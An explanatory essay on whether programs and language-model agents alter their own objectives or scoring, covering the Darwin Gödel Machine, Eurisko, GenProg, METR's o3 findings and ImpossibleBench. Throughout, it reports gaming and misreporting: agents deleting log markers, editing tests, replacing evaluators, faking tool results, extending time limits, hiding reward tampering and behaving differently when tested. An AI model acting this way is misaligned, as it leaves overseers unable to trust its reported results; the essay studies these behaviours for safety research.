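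Line 1 is useful only on the first pass, so after opening the file, the program can overwrite it with an instruction to go straight to line 2. For a route with legs of 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, the total is 20 either way, but the rewritten program finishes sooner.

Now suppose that, before the first pass, the program overwrites line 3 so that it subtracts each length instead of adding it. The same route then totals −20, and a route of length 22 totals −22. A search for the lowest total would now select the longer route, so this single-instruction change, unlike the earlier one, has changed the program's objective.

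Just-in-time compilers rewrite code on a much larger scale. They translate a program into machine instructions while it runs, and often replace the parts it uses most with faster translations. For the loss (w − 2)², a first translation might calculate w − 2 twice and multiply the results, while a faster one calculates it once and squares it. Both give 2.56 at w = 0.4, and a compiler whose translations gave different answers would be faulty.

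One can test whether a rewrite has changed the objective by checking whether the old and new code rank the same set of results in the same order. No procedure can settle this for every pair of programs, so people test a sample of cases or rely on knowing which lines compute the objective.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's theoretical machine has to prove that a rewrite is useful before making it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a working system that relies on tests instead of proofs. It produces coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and repair software. The language model's parameters stay frozen, so an agent can change only the code around the model, such as its tools and instructions. The system repeats five steps:

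1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, which starts with only one.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own benchmark tests and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes this feature into its code, which creates a child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. The parent stays there too.

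The system is more likely to choose parents that score well and have few children. An agent that solves 45% of its tasks and has one child should therefore become a parent more often than an agent that solves 50% and has four. Even weak agents have some chance of becoming parents, because a feature that lowers the score at first may help a later descendant.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, up from 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Newer models solve almost all of the SWE-bench tasks, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), so the scores matter less now than the comparisons within the experiment. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent do all the rewriting,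 progress soon slowed, which suggests that the agents were also getting better at rewriting code. The new code also helped when the agents used a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%.

Most of the changes that Zhang and colleagues describe gave the agents better tools or a better way of working. For example, the first agent could edit a file only by replacing all of it, while later ones could replace a single piece of text. Such changes make an agent more capable without changing which solutions count as good.

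One change came closer to altering an objective. The first agent made a single attempt at each task, but some of its descendants made several and used a language model to select the best. These descendants had gained a working objective, which was the language model's evaluation of each attempt. The benchmark score still depended on the benchmark's tests, so an agent failed the task if the language model selected the second of three attempts and only the third would pass.

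The agents could not edit the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues say that a later version could let agents rewrite these rules, since they are code too. They kept the rules fixed because of the computing time required; a single run on SWE-bench already took about two weeks. They also suggest that a future system could change its tasks as its agents improve, so that improvement would no longer depend on "a single objective". In the version they built, the researchers controlled the standard for improvement, even though the agents rewrote themselves extensively.

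### A perfect score without a solution

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with a different score, meant to reduce a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside the agents. When working from a very long record, the model sometimes wrote a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text, without using the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect this, the agent's code added a special marker to the log whenever it really used a tool. A marker in the model's own text meant that the model had imitated a tool call. On each of three tasks, an agent could earn up to 1 point for avoiding imitated tool calls and, if it avoided them, up to 1 more for using tools in every call to Claude. Its final score was the average over the three tasks.

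The run lasted 150 rounds. Agent 96 scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem, and its ancestors had tried methods such as deleting false tool calls from the text. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2 after only two rounds of edits in its ancestry, without solving the problem. One of the edits removed the markers from the log, so the check could no longer detect false tool calls.

Agent 114's edit was score tampering because it changed the scorer's input. The scoring function did not change, and the agent scored well for the wrong reason. Citing agent 114 as a program that rewrote its objective confuses the objective with the evidence used to compute the score.

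It is less clear whether the language model that wrote the edit was trying to defeat the check. The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and a comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a structured format. The edit broke an instruction to leave the markers alone, but a careless attempt to tidy the log would have received the same perfect score, and the system would have favoured the resulting agent just as much. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see the checking functions, which suggests that some edits in that setting did target the check.

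### A longer time limit

Commentators also cite the AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate machine-learning research. When some of its experiments exceeded the time limit set by its developers, the system edited its script to extend the limit instead of making the code faster.

Extending the time limit changed a constraint but left the scoring the same. Suppose a quick experiment takes one hour and scores 5, while a slow one takes three hours and scores 8. With a two-hour limit, the system can finish only the quick experiment. A longer limit lets it finish the slow one too, but that experiment's score was already 8 under the old limit.

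A system would, however, change its objective if it deleted a penalty for running time from its score. With a penalty of 2 points per hour, the quick experiment would score 3 and the slow one 2. Without the penalty, the slow one would score higher. The AI Scientist's edit still matters for safety, since developers who set a time limit presumably want the program to obey it.

### A model that chooses its own training

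The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the parameters of the language model they used. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model helps to decide how its own parameters change. In the paper's first test, the model reads a passage and writes several lists of statements that follow from it. The program trains a version of the model on each list, then tests that version on questions about the passage without showing it the text. It rewards the list that leads to the best answers and trains the model to write more lists like it.

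Before this process, the model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 32.7% of the questions correctly without seeing the passages. Training on the passage alone raised this to 33.5%, and adding the model's own statements raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of learning to write better statements, the model reached 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it achieved with statements from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. In the small example with one parameter, this corresponds to adding new data points without changing the formula for the loss.

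The second test did let the model change its loss. The model had to solve visual puzzles after seeing a few solved examples, and it chose how to train itself on those examples. It could rotate or flip them, set the size and number of training steps, and choose whether the loss covered all the text or only the answers.

That last choice, like learned loss weights, can change which of two versions of the model is better. A version that predicts the questions well and the answers poorly might have the lower loss over all the text but the higher loss over the answers alone. People wrote both options, but the model picks between them, and SEAL trains it to make choices that lead to correct solutions.

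This is a real change of working objective, though the model has only two losses to choose from. The outer criterion, which the researchers fixed in advance, was whether the updated model solved a new puzzle. With five attempts at each of eight test puzzles, the model succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before it had learned to make these choices. The best settings people had found solved all eight. Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that a model of this size could solve with good settings, so the experiment measures how well the model chose settings rather than its general ability at puzzles.

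SEAL needs a set of questions and answers for every passage it learns from. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own test questions, which would put part of the scorer under the model's control. The model could then earn rewards by asking only about facts it had already put in its training statements, and the reward would not measure whether it had understood the rest of the passage.

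*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, a follow-up from January 2026, notes that a model's instructions for changing itself could in principle be any code. In its experiments, however, the model still supplied only training data and settings, and the task and the method of updating the parameters were fixed.

### Agents that edit the way they improve

Other recent systems let agents rewrite more of the process that improves them. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an early one, Gödel Agent, which inspects its current algorithm, measures its performance, changes its code as it runs, and starts again. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine and keeps its practice of branching from many earlier agents. Each agent is a single editable program that both performs tasks and writes modifications, so it can change how it produces its next modification.

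An agent can change how it produces modifications without changing the standard for judging them. Suppose an agent that proposed one new feature per round rewrites its procedure to draft five and keep the one that looks best. The next agent may be different, but if the researchers still score it on the same benchmark, the outer criterion is the same. To change that criterion, the agent would also have to alter the benchmark or the rule that uses the results.

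Adding more levels of improvement doesn't necessarily give a system more freedom. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes Metaⁿ, a system that builds layers of problem solvers by repeatedly applying the same fixed operation.

In at least one case, researchers changed the objective from one system to the next by changing the standard for choosing agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent's potential by how well its descendants perform. Suppose agent A solves 40% of its tasks and its descendants average 30%, while agent B solves 35% and its descendants average 45%. If both have the same number of children, the earlier Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine's measure favours B.

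### Models that work on their successors

Language models now write much of the code that companies use to develop later models. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This figure counts lines of code, so a line that changes a reward function counts the same as one that changes the colour of a button. It does not measure how much Claude influenced any model's objective.

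In Anthropic's more detailed examples, people set the goals. In one regular test, Claude has to speed up code that trains a small AI model, and the new code must pass the same correctness checks as the old. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Like a just-in-time compiler, Claude rewrote the code to get the same result sooner.

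In another project, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

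In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the next and highest level, the model would also find the problem and decide what to do about it without human involvement. Anthropic said that Claude had not reached this level in any of the work it measured. These are the company's own figures. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that evidence on the subject comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

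In its headline, ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) calls that version the next version of Claude "itself". But under the definition of self-modification used here, a model that writes code for its successor does not modify itself. Its parameters stay the same, and the company could run both models side by side or delete the new one without affecting the old one. The two models seem like one system partly because Anthropic gives them the same name. A parent in the Darwin Gödel Machine does not modify itself under this definition either, because it remains in the archive with its old code.

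One could instead treat the whole archive, or the whole series of Claude models, as a single system that modifies itself. But the Claude models do not produce their successors alone, so a self-modifying system that included them would also have to include Anthropic's staff, who still set many of its goals.

Whether a model sets its successor's objective depends on how much the instructions leave open. If an engineer asks for a reward of 1 when a program passes its tests and 0 when it fails, the model that writes the reward code has not chosen the objective. If the engineer asks only for a reward that encourages helpful answers, the model may have to decide whether a long, thorough answer should earn more than a short one. It would then be choosing part of the objective, even if the engineer approved the code.

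*When AI builds itself* describes no case in which Claude chose a later model's objective. Anthropic says that people still supply the goals, and that Claude is much weaker at choosing goals than at carrying them out. It also tested the judgement of one Claude model, Mythos Preview, on smaller decisions, using 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive turn. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggested next step to the researcher's in 64% of these cases. It did so in only about 20% of a separate set of moments when the researcher had chosen well. These decisions were about how to pursue a goal that a person already had, so the test did not measure whether Claude could choose a good objective for its successor.

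## Whether early programs altered their own scoring

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agent 114 earned a perfect score by removing the markers that a check relied on. Some programs had done similar things decades earlier, and people often cite them as programs that changed their own objectives. The oldest well-known example is Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built at Stanford University to discover new concepts and rules of thumb. Lenat's 1983 paper, *EURISKO*, describes what the program did, and later accounts differ from it in small but informative ways.

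### Eurisko's units and Worth numbers

Eurisko stored each concept as a unit, a named record with a list of slots. One unit described the energy gun, a weapon in a war game called Traveller. Its MyCreator slot recorded who or what had created the unit, and its Worth slot held a number from 0 to 1,000. Energy guns began with a Worth of 500, which fell to 100 after dozens of simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to withstand them. Another slot, MyWorth, rated how useful the unit had been to the program's own research. It fell only from 500 to 400 after comparisons of energy guns with other weapons yielded little.

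Eurisko's heuristics, its rules of thumb for what to try next, were also units, so one heuristic could edit another. In one run, a heuristic led Eurisko to try a more general version of a rule called H12, because H12 had often succeeded. H12's quick test for whether it might be relevant required several conditions to hold at once. Eurisko made a copy that required only one of them. The copy passed its test much more often but was useful no more often than the original. Eurisko deleted the copy and wrote new heuristics to avoid repeating the mistake.

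Lenat stored the program's control loop as units too. The loop chose a topic, then a task within it, then a heuristic to apply, and reviewed the results at each level. Lenat hoped Eurisko would improve this code, but he reports that its attempts "always resulted in bugs". It did slightly better with smaller pieces of code. It found that EQ, a fast test of whether two things are identical, could sometimes replace EQUAL, a slower and broader test. Most of these replacements also caused bugs, but a few made the program faster. Like a just-in-time compiler's translations, these faster versions didn't change any objective. Johnson (1984) mentions in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, an article for general readers, that the program made parts of itself more efficient, but doesn't mention that its changes to the control loop failed.

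The final measure of Eurisko's success was the national Traveller tournament, not Worth. Eurisko designed a fleet that won in 1981 and another that won in 1982. While it was designing, Lenat reviewed the results about every 12 hours of machine time, removed heuristics he thought were invalid, and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win.

Eurisko also exploited the rules of the game without altering them. In Traveller, a hit cut a ship's crew to the next lower power of 10, so a crew of 370 dropped to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. The organisers later changed the scoring themselves, rewriting the rules to remove some of the loopholes Eurisko had found.

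### Heuristic H59

H59 was one of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote. Its Worth quickly reached 999, and at first nobody could see why. Lenat monitored it and found that whenever a new conjecture received a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Lenat doesn't give the formula that turned credit into Worth, but an invented one shows the effect. Suppose every heuristic starts at 500. Each time Eurisko makes a valuable conjecture, every heuristic on the list of discoverers moves halfway from its current Worth to 1,000. Heuristics A, B and C make three valuable conjectures each, so each of them rises to 750, then 875, then 937.5. H59 makes none, but it adds its name to all nine. Its Worth becomes

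1,000 − 500/2⁹ ≈ 999

and it outranks the three heuristics that did the work.

H59 tampered with its score by falsifying the records that the rule for awarding Worth used. The rule and the objective stayed the same. Given the correct list of discoverers, the rule would leave H59's Worth at 500. The false records could still affect what the program did next, because Eurisko preferred heuristics with a higher Worth when other considerations were equal.

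In Johnson's slightly different version, the heuristic searched the new concepts for those with the highest Worth and put its name in their MyCreator slots. It alters records of authorship in both versions, so the difference doesn't affect the classification. Lenat calls it a strange bug, which fits the evidence better than Johnson's comment that the heuristic had, in effect, "learned how to cheat". Eurisko produced new heuristics largely by modifying old ones, and one that recorded itself as the creator of other heuristics' discoveries would gain Worth however it arose. Nothing in Lenat's account suggests that H59 predicted this result or that Eurisko wrote it for that purpose.

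Lenat found this kind of manipulation hard to prevent. Heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, so they could also change any safeguard he added. He eventually created a small core of code that the rest of the program could not modify, much as Samuel had excluded one term of his checkers formula from learning. Lenat doesn't list what the core contained. Protecting only the rule for awarding Worth would not have stopped H59, which never changed that rule. The core would also have had to control what could add names to the list of discoverers, or keep its own log of which heuristic produced each conjecture.

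Eurisko's protected core, which Johnson doesn't mention, is better evidence than H59 for the claim that programs change their own objectives. It shows that Eurisko's heuristics had enough access to rewrite the scoring, and that Lenat took the possibility seriously, but he doesn't report that any heuristic rewrote it.

Another of Eurisko's heuristics came closer to changing the standard for judging heuristics. It classed all machine-written heuristics as terrible and directed the program to eliminate them. If Eurisko had followed this rule, it would have given more weight to a heuristic's origin than to its performance. But the rule was itself machine-written, and Eurisko selected it as one of the first to eliminate.

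Lenat kept Eurisko's source code private for most of his life. In 2023, a copy turned up in public archives, and the following year a programmer showed it running. Anyone can now look for the rule that awarded Worth, check which parts of the program could write to MyCreator, and see whether this copy has a protected core. Running the code might also show whether similar heuristics appear again. But the evidence for H59 is still Lenat's own report. The code can't confirm that H59 reached 999 in a run more than 40 years ago unless a saved copy of the heuristic or a log of that run has survived. If the code dates from after Lenat added the core, it may not show the conditions in which H59 arose.

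### The deleted reference file

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand stories from researchers who evolve programs. An evolutionary program copies candidate solutions with random changes, and usually lets those that score best on its objective function, called a fitness function, have the most offspring.

One of the stories is about GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by making many altered versions of a program and favouring those that do best on a set of tests. In one experiment, the tests compared each version's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many versions suddenly had perfect scores even though they were still broken. One version had deleted the files when it ran, and without them the tests gave perfect scores to that version and the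 others.

Suppose the score is the number of lines that differ from a reference file, and lower is better. Version A gets four lines wrong and version B gets seven. B then deletes the reference file, so the test finds no differences and gives both versions a score of 0. The code that counts differences hasn't changed, but the data it needs is gone. This is score tampering, and it resembles the earlier example in which someone overwrote the data point (1, 2) without changing the formula for the loss.

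Westley Weimer, who helped to develop GenProg, had described the incident five years earlier in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013). In his account, the repaired program deleted a single file of trusted output and then printed nothing. Printing nothing would help if the test treated a missing file as an empty one. In the 2018 version, rival programs that hadn't deleted anything also got perfect scores, which suggests that the test accepted any output once the files were gone. The two accounts agree on the deletion, but they are not independent, because Weimer is one of the 2018 collection's many co-authors. Lehman and colleagues cite as their source *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, by Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, which applied evolutionary repair to low-level code. Weimer's 2013 account also places the incident in work on low-level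 code.

GenProg could produce this result through random changes to code, without understanding the test. Such changes have many side effects, most of which would not have improved a score, but deleting the reference file did. Weimer lists other versions that shut down the command-line program that had launched them, used so much memory that the operating system sometimes shut down GenProg itself, or sent so many emails that Amazon suspected spam.

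Other odd repairs exploited a weak test without changing it. One set of tests checked only that a sorting program's output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. Another set had five tests for a web server, none of which covered the feature with the security flaw, so GenProg removed the feature. When Weimer's team added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair. When the fitness function limited processor time, some versions slept forever, because a sleeping program uses no processor time. Weimer therefore suggests checking whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass any given test.

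### Organisms that stopped copying themselves

The biologist and computer scientist Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing resources. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster, and so copy themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations without this advantage complicating the results, so he tried to block every mutation that made them copy themselves faster.

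Whenever a mutation occurred, Ofria's system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system eliminated it. Copying rates stayed constant at first but later began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying themselves.

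If a parent makes 10 copies an hour, and a mutant makes 12 in the normal environment but none in the test, the system compares 0 with 10 and lets the mutant live. The measurement is accurate, because the mutant made no copies in the test. The rule, the inputs and the stored results are intact. Ofria wrongly assumed that an organism would behave the same way in both places.

The organism's behaviour was an input to the test, but changing that behaviour was not enough to count as tampering. Every program affects its score through what it does, so by that standard a chess program would tamper with its score by playing good moves. The thermostat that blew warm air onto its own sensor was different because it made the sensor show a temperature that the room did not have.

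Ofria next made the test use the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but the organisms evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and those that passed could then copy themselves faster than their rivals. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each family line and eliminating any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

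These organisms had no explicit fitness function to change. The ones that left more descendants became more common, and Ofria's test removed some of them. Ofria made the only two changes to the scoring.

Researchers changed the scoring in several of the other stories too. Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump, and at first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that didn't move. He then scored them by how far their lowest block rose from the ground. Some evolved into a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled over and swung its foot into the air, and they scored nearly ten times as high. Krcah's revision did change the objective, but he made it himself between experiments.

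### What a list of surprises can show

For their 2018 collection, Lehman and colleagues asked for stories of surprising results on mailing lists for researchers in the field. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. This method can show what is possible but not how often it happens, because nobody counted the experiments that produced no story. Ninety submissions would mean that 10% of experiments produced a surprise worth reporting if there were 900 experiments, but only 0.01% if there were 900,000.

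Unpublished cases also bias the collection in the other direction. Lehman and colleagues argue that scientific papers usually report only the final, successful experiment, so researchers fix bugs like these and never publish them. Many surprises have probably been lost this way, so the collection may include far too few of them, while making them seem more typical of experiments than they were. Without a total, researchers can't correct for either problem.

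Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution, although they leave a direct study of its prevalence to future work. Their experience makes the conclusion plausible, but very few of the surprises they report involve altered scoring. Among the anecdotes they group under badly specified fitness functions, the deleted files are the only case in which a program altered anything the scorer used.

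Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs. Other researchers rechecked the repairs in 2015 and found that for 37 of the 55 bugs, none of the reported repairs gave the correct output even on the test inputs. Errors in the software for checking repairs had hidden this. Only 2 of the 55 bugs had a correct repair. False success was therefore common in this experiment, but it was caused by faulty checking that people had written, which someone who knew only the story of the deleted file might not have suspected.

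In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025), Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues now consider GenProg important mainly as an "existence proof" that a program could generate useful repairs automatically. The deleted file and H59 similarly show that programs can tamper with their scores without understanding them. To estimate how often this happens, researchers would need to choose a set of runs before knowing the results and check the scorer after each one.

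## How often language-model agents alter their tests and scoring code

Since 2024, several groups have measured how often language-model agents alter their tests or scoring code, and have found rates from 0 to 100%. Much of this variation comes from differences in the experiments: whether the agent could edit the scorer, whether an honest solution existed, what the instructions said, and what the researchers counted as cheating.

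### A reward function the model could edit

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes one of the first such counts. The company's researchers trained a model in a series of environments that gave it chances to cheat in increasingly serious ways. In the first, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks appeared finished. The researchers then gave the model access to a version of its own code, where it could edit the function that computed its reward. They never trained the model in this last environment, so any tampering there had to carry over from the milder cheating.

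The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%) and hid the tampering in 7 of those. A second model, which Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, made no attempt to tamper in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have tampered about 137 times, so chance does not explain the difference.

Anthropic also tested whether further training could remove the behaviour. Training the model to stop telling users what they wanted to hear substantially reduced tampering, but the model still tampered more often than one that had never gone through the series. Adding training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness throughout the series did not significantly change the rate of tampering.

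The experiment's design strongly favoured tampering. The researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training, and gave it a hidden scratchpad for planning. The result shows that tampering can develop from milder cheating, but 0.14% is not an estimate for any model in public use, and Anthropic did not present it as one.

### o3 on METR's tasks

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do without help, found far higher rates on tasks that it had tried to make resistant to cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) concentrates on OpenAI's o3 model. "Reward hacking" here means getting a high score by exploiting a task's scoring code or set-up instead of solving the task. The term is broader than score tampering because an agent can exploit a scorer without altering it.

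On HCAST, a large collection of software tasks, METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research problems, it was more than 43 times as common, which implies about 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated at some point in every run that METR generated. METR's first explanation is that o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to get around and may have prompted o3 to try. But the RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to seeing the scoring function.

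In several of METR's examples, o3 altered the scorer while the scorer was running. One task was to write a fast program. o3's code took the correct answer that the scorer had already computed and interfered with the timing so that the program appeared to finish almost instantly. In another run, o3 changed the comparison between its answer and the correct one so that any answer would match. In a third, it replaced the evaluator with a version that always reported success.

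Other runs in METR's count involved no alteration. On one task, o3 often wrote code to read the answers as if they were stored within its reach, although METR had supplied none. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking because they looked like a habit from training, but acknowledged that it is unclear whether looking for answers that don't exist is cheating.

Counts of cheating include only the cases researchers find, and METR used two methods to find them. On RE-Bench, it read the runs with suspiciously high scores. If any of these involved cheating, it then read every run on the same task. This method doesn't work on HCAST, where scores cannot exceed 1 and honest solutions often earn full marks, so METR had another language model flag suspicious runs for people to check. METR also tried both methods on runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the five cases they found, both methods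 caught two, only the flagging model caught another two, and only the search for high scores caught the fifth.

The overlap between the two methods can be used to estimate how many cases both missed. The flagging model caught two of the three cases that the other method found, so its hit rate is about two thirds. It found four cases in total, which suggests that there were about six (4 ÷ 2/3). The two methods together found five, so they probably both missed about one. This estimate assumes that the methods miss cases independently, and it is only a rough guide because the numbers are so small. METR warns that its counts may be significant underestimates.

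o3 can apparently recognise, at least some of the time, that it is going against the user's intention, unlike the program that deleted GenProg's reference file. After o3 planned to cheat on the fast-program task, METR asked it whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted.

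Asking o3 to solve a task as intended, or not to cheat, had almost no effect in a test by METR. METR added four different instructions to one task, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. Twenty runs per version are too few to rank the instructions, since 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate between about 46% and 88%. METR also suspects that the scenario was obviously artificial to the model.

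People who took the same tests were paid for high scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. The comparison is slightly unfair because people could cheat in simpler ways, such as starting the clock late, and a few did.

According to a footnote in METR's post, o3 received no reward for its scores on these tests. When it replaced an evaluator, it therefore changed the code that calculated a score for METR, not the objective used to train it. METR interprets the cheating as a habit that o3 learned during training, when high scores were rewarded, and carried over to similar tests.

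### Tests that contradict the instructions

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents cheat. They took existing programming tasks and changed the tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that doubles a number, with a test to check that 2 gives 4. The "one-off" version changes the expected result to 5. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a second one with an expected result of 5, so no ordinary function could pass both. The agents were told to put the written instructions first and to leave the tests alone. Any run that passes has therefore broken the instructions, so the pass rate gives the cheating rate without anyone having to identify cheating in individual runs.

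The benchmark has 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, and 103 shorter problems from LiveCodeBench. Each comes in both versions. The agents could read and edit the test files, submit several times, and see which tests had failed. Honest work always scores 0, so the agents had a strong incentive to cheat.

GPT-5, the strongest model in the comparison, cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It cheated on only 3 of the 103 one-off LiveCodeBench problems (2.9%). More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models were more likely to cheat on the impossible version of a task if its original version was easy. This is some evidence against the idea that difficult tasks lead models to cheat, which was one of METR's possible explanations for the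 gap between HCAST and RE-Bench.

The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect here than in METR's experiment. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5's rate was 92% under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest, which told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. That instruction seems to have made the difference, because removing only the request to "pass all tests" left GPT-5 and o3 both above 85%. But o3's rate was still 33% under the strictest prompt, and a similar change on the SWE-bench tasks lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

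Cheating also fell when Zhong and colleagues let the models end a run by flagging the task for a person. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero for every model but also lowered their scores on the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them and preserved honest performance, but other kinds of cheating continued.

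Those other kinds need separating, because only some of them alter the scorer. Zhong and colleagues sorted the successful cheats into four types:

- The agent edits the test.
- The agent's code changes what counts as equal, so that a wrong answer matches the expected one.
- The agent's code keeps a record of earlier calls and gives different answers to the same question.
- The agent's code recognises the test and gives the answer it demands.

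The first type alters the scorer directly. The second leaves the test file intact but corrupts the comparison the test relies on, so it is also score tampering. The last two don't alter any part of the scorer. They are closer to what Ofria's digital organisms did when they recognised the test environment and behaved differently in it.

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models was of the first type, test editing. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of those tasks, so it edited tests in roughly 40% of its runs. For GPT-5, each of the four types made up more than 14% of its cheating. If every cheat belongs to a single type, test editing made up between 14% and 58% of GPT-5's cheating and occurred in about 8% to 31% of its runs. These figures are rough because Zhong and colleagues classified cheats from two different set-ups together. GPT-5 cheated slightly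 more often than Claude Opus 4.1 but probably altered its tests less often.

A pass proves that the agent broke its instructions but doesn't show why. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 was instructed to replace an outdated setting, but the altered test required the old behaviour. The model kept the old behaviour and gave compatibility with existing code as the reason. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

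They also asked language models to pick out the cheating runs. These monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. If a monitor catches half of all cheats and raises no false alarms, a measured rate of 5% means a true rate of 10%. Counts that depend on such a monitor, like METR's figure for HCAST, could be too low by a similar factor.

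Newer models cheat less often on impossible tasks, though not consistently. *Reward Hacking*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when a prompt discouraged it. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively. On impossible tasks that required operating a computer through its screen, the discouraging prompt lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Claude Opus 4.6 cheated more with the prompt (31.6%) than without it (24.0%). The increase could be noise, but it is a reason not to assume that a prompt that reduces cheating in one model will do so in another.

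### A measurement that cheating made unusable

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, shows how much cheating can distort a measurement of ability. METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than it had with any other public model that it had tested with the same supporting software, but published no rate. It published three estimates of the time horizon instead:

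| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The way researchers count cheating can change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate is 50%. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%, and tasks of this length are beyond its horizon. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%, and they are within its horizon. If the researchers discard the four runs with cheating, the model has solved three out of six, or 50%, and the tasks are exactly at its horizon.

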